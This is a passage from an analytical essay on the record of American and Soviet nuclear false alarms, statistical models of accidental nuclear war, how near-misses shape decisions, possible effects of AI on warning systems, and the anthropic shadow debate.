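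Declassified papers allow a partial check on this estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases on consecutive days. On 5 March 1980, during tests of a new radar, a computer treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as real. NORAD called a missile display conference each time, and no forces reacted. In November 1979, in the memorandum that Odom passed on, Brown had told Carter that that month's accident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Test data got through anyway, but the participants in the 6 March test recognised the problem at once because they had been given 72 hours' notice.

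*3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper for the Joint Staff (Budura, 1980), reports that a small version of the June fault had already occurred on 28 May 1980. The public did not learn of that alarm until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012.

Adding the well-known alarms of 9 November, 3 June and 6 June makes six cases of false data from inside the system in about seven months. NORAD's estimate of two or three a year may still have been about right, although it looks low beside that count. Three of the six cases came from the same chip, and on 6 June NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. The estimate also covered random equipment failures, not mistakes made during tests. Without records, though, nobody could have known whether it was right.

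Even the count of threat assessment conferences is uncertain. On 21 June 1978 the Pentagon called one that lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake at a radar in North Dakota. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski it was the third that year. NORAD's figures show two for the whole of 1978. Odom may have included a call that NORAD classified differently, or one of the two counts may be wrong. Odom's memos and the senators' list do match for 1979 and 1980.

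### Twenty thousand false alarms, or six

The Center for Defense Information, an American research group, reported a much larger number. It counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States from 1977 to 1984 and said more than 5% were serious enough to need a second look. *Let's go No-LOW*, a 2004 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists arguing against launch on warning, repeats these figures.

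We can work out roughly where the total came from. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives conference counts that NORAD supplied.

| Year | Routine | To evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
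| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17,796** | **999** | **6** |

Subtracting the 17,796 routine conferences from 20,784 leaves 2,988 for 1984, in line with the years before it. The 999 evaluations are 5.6% of the routine conferences, which fits "more than 5%". So the Center's false indications were very probably the routine conferences.

If so, the label "false indications" is misleading. Hart and Goldwater say that routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Odom pointed out to Brzezinski that the warning satellites recorded launches almost every day, including American and Soviet ones. Many of the 20,784 indications were probably correct detections of rockets that nobody mistook for an attack, and others were probably notices that someone was adjusting a sensor.

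Marsh, at the other extreme, follows NORAD in calling something a false alarm only if the displays show missiles heading for defended territory when there are none. She finds six in 1978–80, one for each threat assessment conference. But real missiles prompted the March 1980 conference. On 6 June 1980, the displays showed an attack that did not exist and bomber crews started their engines, but the Pentagon called only a missile display conference, so that alarm is not among the six. Linn Sennott and a co-author, whose work Marsh criticises, used a definition between the two extremes, counting every evaluation of a possible threat as a false alarm.

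The number of American false alarms in 1979 is 2, 78 or 1,544, depending on whose definition one uses, so anyone who uses these counts to model accidental war has to choose a definition.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Evaluations rose sixfold between 1977 and 1983, but Marsh gives three reasons that don't imply the system was getting worse: new sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had revised the criteria for calling a conference. Threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980. Marsh credits greater care and writes that there had been no false alarms since. But she also reports that NORAD's commander would now probably stop before calling a threat assessment if the sensor site had detected nothing, and Budura notes that the Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences after the June alarms. Under the new practice, the alarm of 3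 June 1980 might not have led to a threat assessment conference.

According to the National Security Archive, Blair reported in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures. This is consistent with Marsh's figures, because these failures could all have ended at the lowest level.

### What zero launches can show

No American conference has led to a launch. We can use that record to put an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, if we assume that each conference has the same chance p of ending in a launch and that the conferences are independent. The probability of seeing no launch in n conferences is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound depends heavily on which of the senators' counts one uses for n.

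| What counts as a trial | Number of trials | Upper bound on the chance of launch per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conference | 4 | about 53% |
| Evaluation of a possible threat | 147 | about 2% |
| Any conference | 3,850 | about 0.08% |

All three rows rest on the same eighteen months without a launch. In each row, the bound is the risk per trial that would have given a 95% chance of at least one launch in those months. The bottom row looks far more reassuring than the top one because it divides the period into more trials, which lowers the risk per trial but doesn't change the risk for the whole period.

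The chance that a threat assessment conference leads to nuclear war is almost certainly far below 53%, because officers resolved all four conferences without calling in the president, and further decisions would have had to go wrong before a launch. The 53% figure shows only how little the absence of launches can rule out by itself. More years of data help somewhat. Counting Marsh's 999 evaluations as the trials lowers the bound from 2% to 0.3%.

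The assumption that the trials are alike is plainly false. A conference about repositioning a satellite could hardly start a war, so adding thousands of them to the denominator lowers the bound without adding evidence about the dangerous cases. Suppose that four of the 3,850 conferences each had a 10% chance of leading to a launch and the rest had none. The average chance per conference would be about 0.01%, well below the bound, even though the next dangerous conference would carry a 10% risk. The chance of no launch in the eighteen months would still be about two in three.

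The trials are also not independent. One bad chip produced several alarms, and engineers changed the system after each serious failure, so later trials tested a different system. Some of these changes should have lowered the risk, which would make the bound too high for later years.

The most important difference is between calm periods and crises. The eighteen months covered by the senators included the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan but no direct confrontation between the superpowers. Suppose that an evaluation carries almost no risk of launch in ordinary times but a 1% risk in a severe crisis. At the 1983 rate of about five evaluations a week, a two-week crisis would include about ten, which together would carry a nearly 10% risk of launch. A record of evaluations from calm periods could not rule this out, even if it contained 147,000 evaluations instead of 147.

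### Other countries and later years

No comparable figures exist for the Soviet Union. Podvig cites accounts suggesting that alarms reached the central command post of the General Staff "with some regularity", but this provides no total to use as a denominator. The low reliability of the Soviet equipment suggests that there were many false alarms.

The other seven nuclear-armed states have published even less. Britain received some of the American alarms, since NORAD's system automatically sent attack warnings to command centres in Canada and the United Kingdom, according to Brown's memorandum. China has been building its own early-warning satellites and radars, and the Soviet satellite system produced its most famous false alarm within a year of entering service. A false alarm in China might well stay secret, since it would leave no wreckage for another country to find. When India accidentally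 fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the world heard about it within days because the missile landed there and Pakistan announced it.

The American record also becomes thin after 1984, when the public counts of conferences seem to end. Declassification fills the gap slowly. Odom marked his memo on the October 1979 alarm for review in 1999, the government cleared it for release in 2013, and the National Security Archive published it in March 2022, more than 42 years after the alarm. The same release included a secret 1976 American–Soviet agreement on messages about nuclear incidents, which the public may not have known about until 2013. If later documents take as long, an alarm from 2000 would become public in the 2040s.

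The surviving record also depends on who wrote things down. All the documents in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* come from one presidential library, and Odom, who wrote several of the key memos, was unusually interested in the subject. He described the June 1978 alarm because Brzezinski had asked for a short note about it. Without that request, the White House files might contain no record of the alarm.

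The best-known alarms since 1984 became public in unusual ways. Russian news agencies reported the Norwegian rocket of 1995 on the day it flew. In January 2018 an official in Hawaii, unaware of a drill in progress, sent the public an alert of an incoming ballistic missile. The National Security Archive's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert* describes emails showing confusion at American military facilities and officers' frustration over how to communicate with the state. The failure was in civil alerting, not the early-warning system, and it was impossible to hide because the alert went straight to people's phones.

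One writer, in an opinion article on the defence website Warrior Maven, is less worried about the missing years. The writer has asked at nuclear seminars for nearly 40 years and found nobody who knew of a threat conference in which a president had to consider using nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that there was none, since such an event would be hard to keep quiet. It is little evidence about alarms that stopped at a lower level, and people who knew of one might not have been free to talk about it.

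### How many serious incidents remain unknown

Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, even though he calls the record fragmentary. Both can be true because a serious alarm involves many people at several command centres and often leads to an investigation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, retired officers also wrote memoirs and gave interviews, in which they were more likely to describe frightening incidents than routine ones.

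The American record offers some support for the idea that serious incidents are less likely to stay hidden than small ones. Declassified documents have added three incidents, involving a computer mistake in June 1978, test data in March 1980 and a small fault on 28 May 1980. All three were minor compared with the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which the public already knew about. If serious incidents were as likely to stay hidden as small ones, some of the later discoveries should have been serious.

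Other people who study accidental nuclear war expect many more incidents to emerge, including some that would change how the record is understood. Sagan thought he had found only a small part of what was in the American archives, because the search was so laborious. Most other nuclear-armed states, unlike the United States, do not routinely declassify old documents. An archivist or historian may also fail to recognise a dangerous incident in the documents. The records of the 1962 missile test at Vandenberg seem to describe an ordinary launch unless the reader knows what was happening at the neighbouring silos.

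Another reason for doubt is that the incidents that stayed hidden longest came from the most dangerous period. News of the November 1979 alarm, which happened in peacetime, leaked to American newspapers within days. According to the National Security Archive, the false warnings of the Cuban missile crisis remained virtually unknown for many years. Orlov's account of submarine B-59 appeared forty years after the event. The Archive adds that any significant false warnings from the years after the crisis remain to be discovered.

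Podvig is probably right about Soviet false alarms in peacetime. His judgment is less reliable for periods of crisis and for Russia in recent decades, where officers have less freedom to publish, and it does not cover the seven states whose records are almost blank. He also refers only to "the most serious incidents", so there may have been many smaller ones, which a false-alarm rate would have to include.

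The missing incidents may also include a larger share in which an officer believed the false alarm, which would weaken the argument from Petrov. An officer who recognized a false alarm has good reason to tell the story eventually, but one who believed it until someone else intervened has reason to keep quiet, as does his service. If these motives have shaped which incidents are known, the known cases overstate how often people catch false alarms, and better archives would probably lower the estimate.

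## From near-misses to a probability of war

Even a complete list of near-misses would not show how likely nuclear war is, because people can interpret the same event in opposite ways. A near-miss may mean that disaster was likely and the world was lucky, or that the safeguards work.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman takes the first view. He compares each year since 1955 to the toss of a coin that has always landed on tails, meaning no nuclear war. In 1962 the coin teetered before it fell, and he thinks a coin that teeters is probably less heavily weighted towards tails than one that drops flat. His best example is Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000. But its tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with a burst tyre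 and a ruptured tank, a danger that someone who had studied the partial failures could have seen in advance.

A high reliability theorist would point out that all of those aircraft landed safely for decades, and that no nuclear alarm has so far led to a launch.

### Which way the evidence points

We can use Bayes' rule to tell when each reading is right. After an event, we should multiply the odds that the system is fragile rather than robust by the ratio of the event's probability if the system is fragile to its probability if the system is robust.

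Suppose a false alarm has to get past five checks to cause a war. In a fragile system each check catches half of the alarms that reach it, and in a robust system each catches 90%. The table shows how likely an alarm is to stop at a given check.

| Alarm stops at | Fragile system | Robust system | The evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 50% | 90% | Robust, by 1.8 to 1 |
| Second check | 25% | 9% | Fragile, by 2.8 to 1 |
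| Fifth check | 3.1% | 0.009% | Fragile, by about 350 to 1 |

Petrov's decision is mild evidence that the Soviet system was robust if he was the first of several people who would have doubted the alarm, but strong evidence that the system was fragile if he was the last barrier. In the popular story he was the last barrier, while in Podvig's account several remained above him.

The alarm itself is also evidence. If fragile systems produce a serious alarm in 40% of years and robust ones in 10%, an alarm favours fragility by 4 to 1. If the alarm is stopped at the first check, the ratio falls to about 2.2 to 1. So a near-miss can be bad news about the equipment and good news about the people, and an account that reports only one of these is incomplete.

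### A false alarm during a long crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) combined NORAD's data on false alarms with a mathematical model of the warning and launch sequence. Assuming that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

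A rough version of the calculation shows what such a figure depends on. Suppose officers must evaluate 21 possible threats in a 30-day crisis, which was the American rate in 1983, and take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve each one, a typical value in this literature. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long, the chance that a possible threat is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5).

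| Minutes available to decide | Chance that one alarm outlasts them | Chance that at least one of 21 does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | over 99% |
| 8 | 10% | 89% |
| 12 | 3% | 50% |
| 16 | 1% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 7% |

The estimated probability of war can take almost any value, depending on how long leaders have to decide. Later modellers took their decision times from Wallace and colleagues. Under launch on warning, the most likely times range from about 20 minutes for American leaders facing land-based missiles to almost none for Russian leaders facing an attack from a submarine close to their coast.

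The weakest assumption is that a prolonged evaluation could trigger an attack. Some of these evaluations probably concerned real test missiles, whose direction becomes clearer as they fly. Leaders may also decline to launch even when an alarm stays unresolved. For example, nobody launched in response to the Moorestown radar alarm of October 1962, although it stayed unresolved until the predicted time of impact. This is only weak evidence against Wallace and colleagues' assumption, because American forces were not then following the procedures they modelled.

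Their 50% figure also applies only once a crisis has begun. If such a crisis occurred once every 50 years, and every severe false alarm during one led to war, the risk of war would be about 1% a year.

### Hellman's one per cent

Hellman also arrives at about 1% a year, but without counting false alarms. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) describes the four steps to war in his 2008 model: something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba, it does start one, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the exchange grows into full-scale war.

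He found three possible initiating events in 50 years, or 6% a year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) lists them as the American missiles in Turkey, a naval blockade of Cuba threatened in the 1980s, and plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. One of the three led to a crisis, which gives a chance of one in three for that step. He put the chance of each of the last two steps at 10% to 50%. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year for this route. His figure of 1% covers all routes.

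Three events are a very small sample. If such events arrive at random, three in 50 years is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17% a year, at the 95% confidence level. One crisis in three is compatible with almost any true proportion.

Hellman now prefers a simpler argument, which he set out for a US National Research Council study (Hellman 2020, *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*). He argues that a risk of 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving 60 years. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because present policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1%, or roughly 0.3% to 3%. At 1% a year, a child born today would have a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years.

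The upper limit rests on arithmetic, but the lower one depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. Hellman expects about fifteen such crises in a thousand years and reasons that at least one would probably lead to nuclear war. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at no more than one in 100. If the risk is one in three per crisis, fifteen crises would almost certainly include a war, but at one in 100 the chance is 14%. With one crisis every 66 years, Bundy's figure implies a risk of about 0.015% a year, well below Hellman's lower limit. Scouras thinks the evidence on submarine B-59 and other incidents could support either estimate.

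Hellman adds that he has informally polled about 1,000 people over ten years, and that the vast majority agreed with both of his limits. This shows that his intuition is common, but it is not evidence about the risk, because the people he polled had no record of nuclear wars to learn from either.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman (2022) raised his estimate of the risk. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he writes that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years and was now playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that raises the annual risk from about 1% to 17%. At that rate, the world would still have had a 58% chance of getting through the first three years of the war, so its survival is only weak evidence against his estimate.

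### A fault tree for false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a more detailed model of how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch. The model is a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

The model treats alarms as a Poisson process, in which they occur independently and at random, at a constant average rate. If the rate is x a year, the chance of at least one alarm in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). If each alarm has probability p of passing a further step, alarms pass that step at a rate of xp a year. In calm times, war requires an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, its promotion to a missile attack conference with the president, and a decision to launch. In a crisis, an unresolved alarm at the lowest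 level can also reach the leader.

Barrett and colleagues have a good reason to treat crises separately. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), they quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three justified a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence would already suggest an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce a high-confidence warning.

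The model's alarm rates come from Marsh's published conference counts for 1977–83. Its yearly probability of a crisis comes from Hellman, with 2% as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum. The results come from 10,000 runs of the model, each using values drawn from the range for each input.

| | Mean risk per year | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm times | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
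| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

No American or Russian leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the model has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on n alarms that ended well. The average estimate is 1/(n + 2), which is one half with no alarms, one third with one, and about 1.5% with 63. Because each alarm that ends well lowers the estimate, the formula builds in the assumption that near-misses are reassuring.

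This has the odd effect that the number of alarms barely changes the estimated risk, as a simplified version of the calm-period calculation shows. At the rate Marsh's figures imply, the two countries together would have had about 1.7 serious alarms a year, or 63 in the 37 years that the model covers. If none reached a leader, the average chance of promotion is 1/65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65, and then by a one-third chance of launch, gives a risk of about 0.9% a year. If there had been half as many alarms, the rate would halve, but the estimated chance of promotion would nearly double, because fewer alarms would have ended without reaching a leader. The risk would still be about 0.85% a year.

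So the number of alarms hardly affects the result in this part of the model. The result depends mostly on the length of the record and the choice to treat all probabilities as equally likely at the start. Barrett and colleagues notice a milder form of this effect in the full model, and advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

The model may be more useful for comparing policies, because an error in the starting assumptions affects both sides of a comparison. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both kept their forces off alert half the time, as Podvig has suggested, it would fall to 0.5%.

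### How a historical dispute becomes a number

Barrett and colleagues assume that Soviet and Russian procedures work like American ones. They use "launch under attack" in the American sense, meaning a launch after both satellites and radars report an attack, and assume that in a crisis both countries would accept a warning from only one kind of sensor. In Podvig's account, however, Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching.

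If Podvig is right, the model should use a lower probability that a leader launches in response to a false alarm. Its average is one third in calm times and one half in a crisis. For leaders who would wait for explosions, a value like 0.001 would be more reasonable. That removes nearly all of the Soviet contribution to the total risk but does not change the American one, so the total falls by roughly half.

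To support the comparison, the supplement cites a book that Podvig edited, which says a Soviet "missile attack" signal could be based on radar data alone. But that describes how an alarm would reach the leaders, and Podvig disagrees about what they would do next. The correction is also firmer for 1983 than for today, since Russia's published doctrine now allows for launch on warning.

Barrett and colleagues count the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as the only known case in which a leader considered a launch and declined, which is why their average launch probability for calm times is one third. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin ever faced such a decision. If he did not, the model has no cases and the average rises to one half, so a less frightening account of the incident raises the estimated risk. The model's formula for promotion also seems to assume that no alarm has ever reached a leader. If so, the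 model uses the rocket as evidence that leaders decline to launch, but not as evidence that alarms can reach them. Counting it for both would double the estimated chance of promotion.

Hellman estimates probabilities from past incidents more directly. He suggests a probability of around 25% that B-59 would have used its nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. He applies the same principle to Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, where a British general refused an American general's order that risked combat with Russian troops. Because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, Hellman puts the chance that the British general would have agreed at 50%, and leaves the chance of combat to further analysis. But the popular version of the B-59 story has three officers, two of whom agreed to fire, while some veterans doubt that the captain meant to fire at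 all. Counting officers could therefore give two thirds or zero. This method also leaves out the captains of the other submarines, none of whom fired.

### Sixty incidents and no probability

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, expanded the fault tree to fourteen scenarios. In six, a state knowingly strikes first. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and launches in supposed retaliation. They compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, to inform the model.

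They did not calculate a probability because doing so would take "considerable guesswork". They would have to judge how close each incident came to nuclear war, and they note that experts disagree about this, citing Lewis and colleagues on one side and Tertrais on the other. Their caution seems right. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 respondents to estimate the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack within ten years. According to Scouras, the answers ranged from 0 to 100%.

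Only 15 of the 60 incidents are false alarms. In nearly half, leaders threatened to use nuclear weapons, planned for it or considered it without any mistaken warning. The list is not a random sample, and Baum and colleagues searched some categories more thoroughly than others. Still, it suggests that even a perfect warning system would leave much of the risk in place.

The dataset also repeats errors from the retellings. Its entry on the 1983 false alarm says that Petrov declined to report it to his superiors, though he almost certainly telephoned them. A modeller who used the entry to judge how far the alarm travelled would conclude that it stopped one level lower than it probably did.

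### How near-misses change later decisions

How people interpret a near-miss can affect the risk itself, because it influences what they do next. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure, where chance separated the near-miss from the failure. They rated the manager with the near-miss about the same as the successful one, and significantly differently from the one who failed.

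In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data about failures but gave only one group a paragraph about near-misses. Across these experiments, people who knew of near-misses tended to choose the riskier course. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so their choice is hard to defend as a sensible use of Bayes' rule.

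Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes similar results for floods and hurricanes, among professional risk experts as well as the public. But the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people take more risks when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a later questionnaire for measuring whether a person tends to see near-misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience.

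The 2008 experiments do not seem to have been directly replicated, and the evidence on the wider tendency to judge decisions by their outcomes is mixed. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20, and again found that outcomes affected people's ratings of decisions. But *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a related result about how outcomes affect judgments of whether a decision was ethical.

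Organisations can also learn from near-misses better than individuals in a laboratory do. Airlines learn from close calls, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). Harold Brown's reassuring memorandum after the alarm of November 1979 looks more like the reaction that Dillon and Tinsley describe, though Brown had some grounds for reassurance in the sensor data.

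### What the models would need to cover AI

None of these models has a variable for AI. Barrett and colleagues' model comes closest to what is needed, because it separates how often alarms occur, how long they take to resolve, how likely they are to be promoted, and what the leader decides. An AI system could change all four, and not necessarily in the same direction.

Suppose AI analysis cut the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to 2. With 12 minutes available, the share of alarms still unresolved would fall from 3.2% to about 0.25%. But suppose the system also confirmed some false alarms as real attacks, and officers believed it. In a crisis, these errors would cancel the gain if they affected more than about 3% of false alarms. In calm times even a much lower error rate could do harm, because an unresolved alarm then poses little danger in the model, whereas one that a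 trusted system has confirmed might go to the president. Modellers would need to measure both the resolution time and the rate of false confirmations on the same alarms.

They would also need to stop assuming that failures are independent. If one AI system interprets both satellite and radar data, a single error could make the two appear to agree.

A new system has no record of real alarms, so the formula that Barrett and colleagues use for untried events would give it an average failure rate of 50%, which would reflect only the lack of data. Simulated alarms could supply some data, but the system would have to pass about 3,000 tests without an error to show, at the 95% confidence level, that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. Even then, the result would apply only to alarms like the simulated ones. The tests would also have to simulate real attacks, because the false-alarm models do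 not count missed attacks.

Finally, these models use constant rates, so they cannot represent how past near-misses may change people's behaviour. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, officers who have seen a machine's errors end harmlessly several times may feel safer and check its output less carefully. The probability that they catch its next error would then depend on how the earlier ones ended.

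## What survival does to the evidence

Officers who feel safer after a run of harmless alarms may be complacent, or they may be learning from experience. Some people think nobody can learn from such a run, because an alarm that ended in nuclear war would have left nobody to look back on it. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a 2013 blog post about nuclear deterrence, sets out their argument that the Cold War was an experiment in which success was the only result anyone could observe, so its success does not show how well deterrence worked.

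If that is right, decades without nuclear war are no evidence that people catch false alarms. This is a much stronger claim than the familiar warning about survivorship bias, the distortion that arises because failures drop out of the record.

### Lost witnesses

The holes in aircraft that return from combat show which hits a plane can survive, because planes that take worse hits do not come back. The record of attempts to stop a false nuclear alarm could be skewed in the same way. Suppose a Soviet watch officer had reported that an alarm was false, his superiors had overruled him, and a nuclear war had followed. The war would probably have destroyed the command centre, the archives in Moscow and most of the people who knew about his report. Survivors elsewhere would have known about the war, but not about the officer who tried to prevent it. An officer whose intervention works can live to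 describe it. Historians would therefore find too few failed attempts, even if they had no preference for stories about heroes.

So far, though, survivorship bias can have hidden little, because everyone knows that no false alarm has started a nuclear war. An air force knows how many planes took off and has to work out what happened to the missing ones. With nuclear alarms, we know that none led to nuclear war but not how many there were. Survivorship bias could still hide a smaller failure, such as a fatal mistake on a submarine that sank with its whole crew.

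The stronger claim is about observers, not records. A catastrophe that killed everyone could not appear in anybody's past, however good the archives. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because they would have left no observers. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes account of the conditions under which observers can exist.)

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from their own history will put it too low. In their simplest model, P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humans survive it. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which about 74,000 years ago may have cut the human population to about 1,000. They suppose that such an eruption has an even chance of happening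 in each million years (P = 0.5) and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one (Q = 0.1).

Imagine 200 planets like Earth. Over a million years, 100 of them have an eruption, and people survive on 10 of those. People also live on the 100 planets that had no eruption. Of the 110 planets that still have inhabitants, 10, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. In general, if P is the probability of a catastrophe and Q is the probability that people survive it, the share of inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Here P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, so the share is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

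If the inhabitants pooled their records and took 9% as the true risk, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Survival can also select for catastrophes of the right size. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which contains an earlier version of the model, Ćirković points out that only a narrow range of asteroids could have ended the age of the dinosaurs in a way that led to humans.

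Applying the model to nuclear war takes some care, because Ćirković and colleagues write mainly about natural hazards. They count nuclear war among the threats to human survival, but say that ancient history generally offers little evidence about man-made hazards. They also limit the bias to hazards whose frequency people estimate largely from Earth's own record. Astronomers can look for asteroids directly, and that evidence does not depend on anyone having survived an impact. Similarly, nuclear researchers can study sensors, launch procedures and alarm logs instead of counting the years without a war.

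### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but denies that survivors will underestimate the risk. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on a planet with supervolcanoes. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack knows Q. In a long geological record, he finds that eruptions preceded some fraction of the generations and that none killed all life. Thomas argues in four steps that Jack should take this fraction as a good estimate of P.

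1. Someone who tosses a coin many times should conclude that the chance of heads is close to the observed frequency of heads.
2. A dog that might have barked makes no difference. Suppose the dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but stays silent throughout. Silence is likelier if there were few heads, but the person tossing the coin already knows how many there were. Once that number is fixed, the silence carries no further information about the coin.
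3. It also makes no difference if the outcome affects how many people exist. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies Earth's record. For her, an eruption is like heads and a fatal eruption is like a bark, except that a fatal eruption would have prevented later generations on Earth from existing.
4. Jack should believe what Jill believes. They can share all their evidence about Earth's history. The one thing they cannot share is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, and this has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

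Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past. Thomas thinks this difference is irrelevant, because people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had. Even if every eruption is fatal, so that Jack could not have found any, a long run of generations without one should still convince him that eruptions are rare, just as 1,000 tails in a row should convince someone that a coin almost never lands heads.

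Thomas expects opponents to attack the third step. Someone who did not know which person they were, and then found out, would have reason to think it more likely that the world has few people, because the chance of being any particular person is higher when fewer people exist. On some theories, this affects what Jill should believe about any event that changes the size of the population. Thomas answers that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how a coin toss affects the number of people in the world. That seems to me the right methodological choice, though he has not proved it.

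The two sides can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about the result. Suppose the chance of an eruption before each generation is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, that life survives 10% of eruptions, and that Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations. The chance of life lasting that long is 39% at the lower rate but only 0.14% at the higher one, so survival favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Given survival, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is 10% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher one, which favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues' factor of 5.5 reflects only this second comparison. Together, the two comparisons favour the lower rate, which is also the observed rate, by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 would give exactly the same odds.

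Ćirković and colleagues' own general formula gives this result too. If there are N occasions for a disaster, each happens with probability α, and each kills everyone with probability β, then the probability of surviving and seeing k disasters is

C(N, k) × αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k occasions out of N. The lethality β appears only in the last factor, which is the same for every value of α and so drops out when one value is compared with another. With two disasters on four occasions, one of the cases they plot, the value of α that fits best is one half, the observed frequency.

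### Taking existence as given, or counting it

The dispute is over whether people should count their own existence as evidence. If they condition on it, they take it as given under every hypothesis before they look at anything else, so it cannot favour a safe world over a dangerous one. Counting it as evidence instead favours whichever hypothesis made their existence more likely.

Surviving the Cold War makes it more probable that the Cold War was safe, by Bayes' rule, because survival is likelier in a safe Cold War than in a dangerous one. Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, thinks people are tempted to take survival as given because anyone discussing the Cold War must have survived it, however dangerous it was. That is true but misleading. It means that the probability of survival, given the discussion, is 1 whether the Cold War was safe or not, but the question is how probable a safe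 Cold War is, given survival. Armstrong put the question to seven people at or around a conference on effective altruism, and five got it wrong.

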